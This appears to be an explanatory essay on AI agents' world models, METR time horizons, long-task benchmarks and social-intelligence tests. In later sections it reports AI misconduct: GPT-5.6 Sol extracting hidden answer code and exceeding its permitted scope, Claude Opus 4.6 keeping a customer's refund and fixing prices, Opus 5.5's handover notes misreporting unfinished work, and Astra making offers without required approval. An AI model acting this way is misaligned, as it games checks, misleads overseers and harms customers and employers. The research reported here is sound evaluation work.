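| Arrangement | Correct predictions of the next picture | Score |
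|---|---|---|
| No simulator | – | 79.1% |
| Agent writes its own | 13.9% | 85.4% |
| Agent asks a builder for one | 16.2% | 88.5% |
| Automatic repair | 88.1% | 83.1% |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate simulators, but not the best play. The order of the last three arrangements is uncertain because each played each game only once. Still, automatic repair should have won easily if accuracy mattered most. A simulator can get a decorative counter wrong in every picture while getting every wall right. Even if it predicts each move perfectly, the agent may not know what to aim for.

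In one game with a gripper and coloured blocks, the agent's simulator reproduced every move seen so far, but the agent had no evidence of what counted as winning. It guessed that the blocks should form a horizontal row, then a vertical one, then several variations. Each time, it used the simulator to find a long plan that produced the arrangement, but the game did not respond. After 314 moves, the agent had not completed any levels.

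In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and three runs of each. Every arrangement, including play without a simulator, now averaged at least 98.68% on the public games. The remaining benefit was fewer moves. Automatic repair reduced GPT-6.2 Sol's moves per game by about 4.5% but raised the cost of playing all 25 games from $26 to $164. It reduced Claude Fable 5.2's moves by 12 to 14%. The two Claude models in the study almost never built a simulator through Tycho's tools unless the harness required it, though they did write their own search programs.

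These models may be keeping something close to a program in their notes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two moving parts. In other notes, it recorded the coordinates of the controls, or the player's position, direction and load on a given turn. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. Such notes fall between a textual model and an executable one, because no computer can run them but they state rules and positions exactly enough for the language model to work out what follows.

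When Astra could run code, it wrote a separate set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw. A common failure in earlier models was to notice correctly what a move did but draw the wrong conclusion about the game as a whole. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls this "True Local Effect, False World Model".

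### LeCun's case against learning from text

The games show that a language model can build a model of a small, strange world. Yann LeCun's objection is about the ordinary physical world. He argues that a system trained to predict text learns only a small part of human knowledge, because people know a great deal about the physical world that nobody writes down, such as how a full cup feels when it starts to tip.

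In talks, he supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. Poolside's 30 trillion tokens of training text, at about three bytes each, come to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A small child has therefore seen about as much data as a large language model is trained on, and has learned physical skills such as pouring a drink without reading any text.

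The comparison counts bytes, which are a poor measure of information. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while people write text to tell each other things they don't already know. A child also chooses what to look at and touch, and is born with a brain shaped by evolution. The calculation makes it plausible that video contains a lot of information that text lacks, but it can't show how much of that information an intelligent system needs.

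LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model generates text one token at a time. If each token has a small independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course about 37% of the time. Coding agents weaken this argument because they can find and correct their mistakes. Agents that finish a week's work generate far more than 1,000 tokens, so either they make such errors much less often than this or, more probably, they correct many of them.

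LeCun's alternative, set out in 2022, is a system that learns from video to predict abstract descriptions of what comes next, and plans by searching for actions with good predicted results. V-JEPA 2 is an early version of the predictor. Rodionov's agent also plans by searching a world model, but it gets that model from a language model, which LeCun thinks can't supply one. Language models now control robots far better than they did two years ago, but they still fail at laundry and fitting puzzle pieces, the kinds of tasks they would be expected to fail at if LeCun is right.

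### A proof that capable agents contain a world model

Unlike LeCun, Rodney Brooks proposed that an intelligent system could do without an internal model, because it can always look at the world directly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design.

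The proof shows how to extract the predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. With its first action, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either having the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes or having it open more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 20 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. Its choice switches when *k* is about 70, which gives the probability that the door opens. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the rules of the whole environment.

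The theorem states how accurate the result must be. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate. The depth *n* is the greatest number of subgoals in a row that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the example, each push counts as two subgoals and the initial choice as one, so n = 201. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, δ is 0.1, and the error is at most √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / (200 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.048. The estimate must lie between about 65% and 75%. It is just as accurate for an agent that reaches only 10% of the best possible chance but can handle goals with 1,801 subgoals, so long-range ability requires a good model even in an unreliable agent. Rare events are an exception. If the door falls off its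 hinges 1% of the time, the first agent's error can be slightly more than 1 percentage point, so the agent need not know that this can happen.

The proof assumes strict conditions. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions to choose from, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It must also be competent over a sequence of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a recoverable world model.

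*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of these conditions but still assumes a finite number of states. The result still holds for agents that see only part of the state, and for agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Random choices make the estimate less precise. For the door, the error bound grows from 4.8 to about 7.4 percentage points.

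The theorem is a serious problem for Brooks's proposal, at least where its conditions hold. It proves that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour, but the agent need not contain a separate simulator or consult one before it acts. The theorem also describes an agent that is already competent at its first move, so it does not explain learning in an agent like Rodionov's, which starts each game knowing almost nothing about it.

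The theorem leaves open where the model comes from, so it does not settle the dispute with LeCun either. A system could acquire a model from video, from text or by writing a program. The model only has to cover the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that is very good at long software projects must be able to predict how software behaves, but may be unable to predict whether a shelf will hold. If LeCun is right that text cannot teach a system enough about the physical world, the theorem implies that a system trained on text will fail at many long physical tasks. If such a system succeeds at them, it must have learned a model of the physical environment those tasks involve.

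### When the world is not a grid

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unusually well suited to world models written as code, because the same move in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize warns that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and Rodionov considers it an open question whether the approach will extend from small games to real domains.

Noise would make the exact check unusable. If a camera misread one cell in a thousand, it would read a grid of 4,096 cells without error only 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 1.7% of the time, so even a perfect simulator would seem wrong in about 98 pictures out of 100. An agent that tried to repair the simulator would invent rules to explain the camera's mistakes. It would instead have to prefer the model that makes the observations most probable without too many special rules. Programs can assign these probabilities, as they do in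 PoE-World, but a failed prediction then no longer proves that a rule is wrong, and the agent may need many repetitions to distinguish a wrong rule from a chance error.

Hidden information causes trouble even in the games. One game limits the number of moves but doesn't state the limit, and shows the moves remaining as a bar of 64 cells. After one move the bar has 63 cells, which is consistent with any limit from 43 to 127. After two moves it has 61, which narrows the limit to between 43 and 51. The actual limit is 50. Lehmann and colleagues let the simulator return several possible pictures in such cases, or make no prediction for cells it has no information about. A robot in a kitchen has far more to keep track of, including what is inside every closed cupboard.

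Simulating continuous quantities adds errors that grow. If a simulator gets a rolling ball's angle slightly wrong and each bounce increases the error by half, the error will be nearly eight times as large after five bounces. Engineers have written good physics simulators for rigid objects, and a coding agent can use one instead of writing its own. It would still have to estimate the weight and friction of the objects in front of it, and cloth or spilled milk is much harder to simulate than a box. A planner can sometimes avoid these problems by predicting less. MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2020, learned to plan in board games and video games by predicting only what mattered for its decisions, such as who was likely to win, rather than what the screen would look like.

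Some systems combine the two kinds of world model. A program keeps track of the state, such as where everything is, what the player is carrying and which doors are locked. It draws a rough version of the scene, with outlines and distances, and a video model turns this into realistic pictures. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer1, from 2025, can do the second part, turning outlines, depth maps and labelled regions from a simulator into lifelike video for training robots. The program keeps track of a door behind the viewer for as long as it runs, while Genie 3 might lose it after a minute. The video model adds details such as reflections and worn paint, which would be tedious to program.

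The video model can still draw a full cup where the program has an empty one, so something has to check the pictures against the program's state. An agent in a real room also has to do the reverse and update the program from what it sees. For the shelf, code could store the position of each box and calculate the load on each bracket. But the agent would have to estimate the weight of the boxes and the strength of the screws by looking at them, and a video model could make a convincing film of the shelf either holding or collapsing.

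## Goals, planning and long tasks

An agent that predicts a shelf will collapse still has to decide what to do. It might aim to save the boxes, the shelf or the person underneath, and each aim needs a different plan. Discussions of goals and planning often combine four abilities, which the example of the shop with two spreadsheets helps to separate.

The owner states a goal by asking the agent to explain the gap between two totals, and the agent meets it by accounting for every dollar. The agent breaks the goal into steps when it decides to match the orders before comparing their amounts. It infers an unstated goal if it realises that the owner also wants to know which total is right. It would choose its own goal if it noticed that one customer returns half of what she buys and decided, without being asked, to find out why.

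Programming tasks with ready-made tests mainly exercise the ability to break a stated goal into steps and carry it out. They also require some guessing about what people want. Poolside's models, for example, never see the tests that will score their work. But someone else has chosen the task, judged it worth doing and decided what counts as success. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to infer the aim of an unknown game, the designers set that aim.

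### How METR measures a time horizon

In 2025, AI agents often had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string the steps together, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR therefore began measuring agents by the length of the tasks they could complete.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks to test AI agents, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task that takes a person about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

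Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, p falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

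tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.815, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The top row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

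A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of a given length, and success can vary widely from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

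### The latest figures and their limits

From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and expected a horizon of one work month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The horizon is now about a work week and doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, it will reach a work month around the middle of 2027. This growth is in work that a computer can check.

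The human times are a weak point because many are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite. The problem is worse for long tasks, since only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The newest suite adds still longer tasks, and Faisal reports that its human times are mostly estimates.

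ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to see how much this matters. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same. The rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless the errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones.

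There have also been too few tasks near the top of the range. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 between one and four hours, where most of the measured progress of 2025 took place. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Even where tasks are plentiful, the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

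An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

The people METR timed were new to each project, which makes a large difference to how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve problems from METR's own software. A task that takes a contractor a 40-hour week might therefore take a maintainer between two and eight hours.

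Results from real work are lower still. Faisal gives the figures behind Naam's comparison, which put the 80% horizon on internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Some tasks employees assign may be impossible for anyone, which would lower these figures. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over a six-month period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI required at least one human intervention.

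### Errors over many steps

LeCun's calculation about tokens applies to any task in which every step must succeed and errors are independent. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes it about 90% of the time. To complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, an agent has to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

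The calculation changes if the agent can catch its mistakes. Gorman considers the chance C that a step contains no error and the chance P that the agent catches an error before it spreads. The chance that a step does no lasting harm is then

R = C + (1 − C)P

If C is 0.99 and the agent catches nine errors in ten, R is 0.999. Checking raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%, even though the agent makes as many errors as before. Gorman remains doubtful, because even 0.999 is far too low for very long tasks and very few software teams have been that reliable. He thinks better checks would eventually cost more than they save, and that the most economical arrangement still includes a person.

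Yet human teams finish projects with many thousands of steps, even though by Gorman's account most of them are less reliable than that. They can because an error that spreads usually creates extra work but doesn't ruin the project. A programmer can find a month-old mistake, return to an earlier version and redo the work that depended on it. If an agent noticed every error at once and repeated the step, it would need about 101 tries to complete 100 steps at 99% reliability. Errors are harder to repair when an action is irreversible, like a payment, or when nothing reveals the mistake, as when a sale is booked in the wrong month. Software is therefore a good place to learn to find and repair mistakes, since old versions are easy to restore and tests expose many errors.

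Kwa and colleagues found direct signs that agents were getting better at recovering from mistakes. They examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets are not strictly comparable because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

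The shape of the success curve might also show whether agents recover from errors. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work in a task. Its success rate then halves with every additional h minutes, as in radioactive decay. This rule would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but METR measured 25.

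A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, fits better. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale. The risk of failure is constant if κ is 1, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. GPT-5's two horizons fit a κ of about 0.67. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates by Hamilton of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since concluded that agents' risk probably declines during a task rather than staying constant.

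This curve could mean that agents recover from errors, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce it. Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failure per hour on half of tasks and a 90% risk on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same 50% hourly risk, it would complete 25% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 41% because nearly all of its successes are on the easy ones. The risk therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within each task. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that differences in difficulty are large. To measure recovery, researchers would have to record what happens at each step of a run.

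### Freelance projects and simulated businesses

Outside software, the trend is less certain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

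The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, such as animations, architectural drawings, product designs and games. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than about 11 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Many of the rejected submissions were incomplete or looked amateurish, and some of the files would not open.

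By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% on the index and GPT-6 Astra about 21%, according to a table in Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. Astra can complete software tasks that take a person a week, yet it failed on about four-fifths of the index's projects, many of which had taken people less than two days. Planning may not be the main reason, because much of the work is visual. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, and for every project it includes, the client had already decided what to buy. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence that progress on long tasks extends beyond work with automatic tests.

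*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

A business needs steady attention for much longer than a project does. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each step is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result over five runs, about $2,218 in money and goods, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. A human tester ended with $844.

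In one failed run, Claude assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come. When it couldn't stock the machine, it decided to close the business instead of checking for the delivery again. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Claude tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. The original mistake was small and easy to correct, so the run shows how much long tasks depend on recovering from errors. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up, so a larger context window alone would probably not have prevented them.

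Later models were much steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and when it had competitors, it arranged with them to fix prices. It pursued the stated goal better than earlier models had, but it ignored limits that most owners would take for granted.

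### Measuring goal-directedness

Vending-Bench scores don't show whether an agent was unable to do something or was able but failed to do it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate the two. It defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its capabilities towards its given goal.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build a tall tower from blocks. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement contains some error, so careful work means measuring several times. The researchers first test the parts of the job separately, such as estimating heights and carrying out a plan. From these results they calculate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. In simplified form, the score is

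G = (actual result − random result) / (expected result − random result)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower of 40 centimetres, the model should be able to build one of 100 given its abilities, and it actually builds one of 85. Then G is (85 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.75. A weak model that does its best can score 1, while a strong one that measures each block only once can score much less.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. But combining several skills may itself be a skill, so a model that does each part well separately but gets confused doing them together would look unmotivated. The models also date from early 2025, before the long autonomous runs of 2026.

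*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent on finding its way through a grid to a goal, comparing its moves with the best possible ones. The agent did worse on harder grids, but changing a grid without making it harder had little effect. It also coped when it had to reach an intermediate goal first, though irrelevant things that looked like goals could distract it. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read a particular fact from the model's internal activity. The probes could recover roughly where the agent and its goal were, so the model did represent its goal internally, which makes it less likely that its sensible moves were mere habit.

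More goal-directedness is not always better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope to complete a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated in METR's tests, exceeded its scope 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one test, run by the company that made both models, but it suggests that a model can become more capable without using forbidden means to pursue its goals.

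### Whether general intelligence needs goals of its own

All these tests give the agent its goal. In an influential 2007 definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which doesn't require the agent to choose those goals. In their mathematical version, the environment supplies a reward and the agent tries to maximize it.

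The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can infer little about a system's intelligence from where its goals came from. Eric Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), proposing that a collection of AI services, each with a limited assignment, could do everything people want from general intelligence without needing a single agent with lasting aims of its own.

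Others think that a system has to set its own goals to become general. Colas and colleagues (2022) use the term "autotelic" for agents that invent their own goals and learn by pursuing them. A child with a box of blocks builds a tower, then a taller one, then a bridge, and picks up skills that no adult planned to teach. An agent that only does assigned tasks will learn only what its designers thought to assign. Experiments with Voyager, the Minecraft agent that proposed its own next task, give some support for this view. When its designers replaced the proposals with a random sequence of tasks, it discovered 93% fewer kinds of item.

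The biologist Johannes Jaeger makes a more fundamental objection in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024). He argues that living things have goals because they must keep themselves alive, and that a machine with an assigned objective only imitates having goals.

Jaeger's argument may show that a machine's goals are not really its own, but it does not include an example of a task that such a machine would fail, which is what matters for a definition based on the tasks people can do. The Voyager result does involve a task in which choosing a good next step made a large difference. But Voyager's designers had already given it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, so it had to choose intermediate goals but did not need a final goal of its own.

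Deciding which research is worth doing is harder. Models had to do this when METR asked them to design evaluations. None of the designs was useful, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The models improved while still working on assigned tasks, which is some evidence that this kind of judgement does not depend on having final goals of one's own.

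A supporter of self-chosen goals could answer that a very broad assignment settles almost nothing. An agent told to do useful research has to pick a question, decide when to abandon it and judge what counts as useful, so in practice it chooses most of its own goals. It mainly lacks the freedom to reject the assignment, as an employee can by resigning. People who regard general intelligence as a kind of independence will think this freedom essential, but it is hard to describe as a cognitive task. A broad assignment also requires knowledge of other people. An agent told to make a shop more profitable would have to come up with its own projects and know which of them the owner would never allow, such as withholding a refund owed to a customer.

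## Social intelligence

An agent that runs a shop needs to know what the owner would never allow, and the accounts won't tell it. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, describe social intelligence as the ability to understand other people, communicate well and coordinate with them. Adding the rules that people expect each other to follow gives four parts:

- theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want
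- communication, or telling and asking people the right things at the right time
- cooperation, or fitting one's own work to what others are doing and keeping promises to them
- knowledge of norms, such as who may decide something and what has to stay private

Resolving the shop's seven disputed orders from 31 March requires all four. The agent has to realise that the sales team may not know the accounting rule. It has to ask the accountant a question she can answer without opening both spreadsheets, finish its own part in time for her to check it, and leave the choice of rule to her.

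### False beliefs on paper

Psychologists often test theory of mind by asking about a false belief. In the best-known version, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The child knows the marble is in the box, so the right answer, the basket, requires keeping Sally's belief separate from the facts. Most children can do this from about age four, while younger ones usually choose the box.

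Language models take the test as a written story. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) used 40 new tasks with eight scenarios each, and a model got credit for a task only if it was right on all eight. In most of them the character's belief was true, so a model could not succeed by always naming the old location. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in 2023, about as many as six-year-olds do. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless by mistake. It seemed to understand these stories but avoid giving a definite answer about what the speaker knew.

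These results are weak evidence that a model will use the skill at work. The Sally story appears in many books and articles, so a model may recall the answer without working it out. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Even when the bag was transparent, the model answered that a person looking at it would believe it held chocolate.

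A written test also makes the task much easier for the model, because it states who saw what, leaves out most irrelevant details and includes a direct question about one person's belief. An agent in an office may have a month of messages to read, and it has to notice without prompting that the sales manager's beliefs are relevant.

Gu and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recognise what a person knows but fail to use it when predicting or judging that person's behaviour, even in short stories. In one story from their test, *SimpleToM*, a can of crisps on a supermarket shelf has mould inside, and Mary takes it to the till. GPT-4o correctly said that characters like Mary were unaware of the problem 96% of the time. But it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two options. When asked whether the behaviour was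 reasonable, it was right only 15% of the time, because it judged people as if they knew what the reader knew. Newer models would probably do better on all three questions, but real jobs are more demanding than short stories.

### A software company with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu et al., 2026) tests coding agents on 101 development assignments, each in a different real software project. For every assignment, the agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who each have specific responsibilities and know only some of the facts. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. On average, six colleagues hold requirements it needs, and it must also search documents and old messages and resolve contradictions. The reference solution typically adds nearly 3,000 lines of code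 across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if the work passes every private test.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests of new behaviour but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely wrote to its colleagues and found out only about 2% of the requirements they held.

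Lei et al. found that Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item of work to the colleague responsible for it, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, one reason was that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never asked again. Its handover notes would also have misled a manager who relied on them, because 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, nearly a third, failed their tests.

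Poor communication explains only part of the low completion rate. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments. The assignments are large, and one failed test fails the whole assignment. If an assignment had ten independent requirements and an agent had a 79% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 9% of the time. The 16-point increase is therefore a better estimate than the completion rate of what the agents lost by having to get requirements from other people and scattered records.

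Some of the communication failures also look fairly easy to fix. A program could list every unanswered question and remind the agent of them each hour, and a coding agent could write that program itself. Reminders would not help DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not ask.

### Knowing what is not yours to decide

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) keeps the technical work easy. An agent spends a day in one of 60 occupations, with colleagues who have their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks include 566 checks, each for one thing the agent must or must not do, and the agent fails a task if it fails any of that task's checks.

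In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the schedule and tell the right people. An advertiser had paid for time during the displaced show, and a contract in the agent's files requires the sales manager to approve any replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra attempted the task three times. It did everything correctly once, but in the other two runs it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already read it.

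Astra, the best of the eleven models, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single attempt. Of the tasks with three scored attempts, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. The 50.0% figure matters more to an employer, because an unauthorised promise to a customer can do damage even if the next one is approved.

Professionals did some of the same workdays, most of them with an AI assistant. The last column of the table shows how far ahead of the professionals the average agent was.

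| Type of check | Average agent passed | Three strongest passed | Average agent's lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 92.8% | 96.1% | 26 points |
| Organisational, such as getting approval | 76.3% | 89.2% | 21 points |
| Discretion and fairness | 61.3% | 74.1% | 1 point |

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times as fast as real time. The one-point lead on discretion could easily be chance. Still, the agents were clearly ahead on the other organisational checks, so their failures do not show that they are worse than a newcomer at office life in general.

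Agents that failed a test of discretion most often gave a secret away while refusing to share it. Suppose someone asks whether a colleague is leaving, and the agent replies that it cannot discuss her departure before Friday. The agent has followed the rule against answering but has not considered that the listener will infer she is leaving. This is a failure of theory of mind that a standard false-belief question, such as where Sally will look for her marble, would probably not reveal.

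The failed offer to the advertiser has a different explanation, which is that the agent probably failed to recognise the offer as a violation. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read records of workdays and judge whether the agent had handled them well, without showing them the checks. The models approved of both days with the unauthorised offer in all 30 readings, and in 19 of their explanations they mentioned the offer and defended it. Longer reasoning won't help much if it starts from the wrong norm. Across nine models, more reasoning led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back.

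Norms differ between companies, and people can disagree about them. In this study, reviewers outside the research team judged about 89% of the checks they reviewed to be fair. The study kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so they are harder than a random sample of office work. The scores are more useful for comparing kinds of failure than for estimating how often an agent would fail in an ordinary job.

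### Are simulated colleagues like people?

Language models play the colleagues in both benchmarks, so an agent could do well by learning what other models respond to. Barres et al. tested this by having three different models play the colleagues in 30 of their tasks. The scores of the three agents they tried did not change significantly, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the results. However, all three models playing colleagues could differ from people in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated colleagues may be more patient or cooperative than people.

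Real developers are less consistent than most simulated ones. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) bases its simulated users on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. A user might begin by saying only that an exported file "looks off", then blame the wrong part of the program, and give useful guidance only in the third message. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs after one message (31.9%), but GPT-6 Astra had fixed the most after eight (81.9%), so the ranking of these agents depends on how patient the simulated user is.

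*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes a test that combines ordinary duties with a project that needs help from other departments. The agent works a nine-hour day with 15 coworkers. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days without missing a duty or doing anything forbidden, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. According to Barres and colleagues, the coworkers in this test speak lines that the designers wrote in advance. Scripted coworkers make it easier to compare agents fairly, but they cannot react when an agent is rude or confusing.

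None of these tests covers what happens over months. Someone who gets the same question three times may stop answering, and someone whose secret the agent revealed will tell it less next time. Real colleagues can also make the job easier by noticing that a newcomer is lost and offering information unasked. Simulated offices could therefore make agents look better or worse than they would be in a real office.

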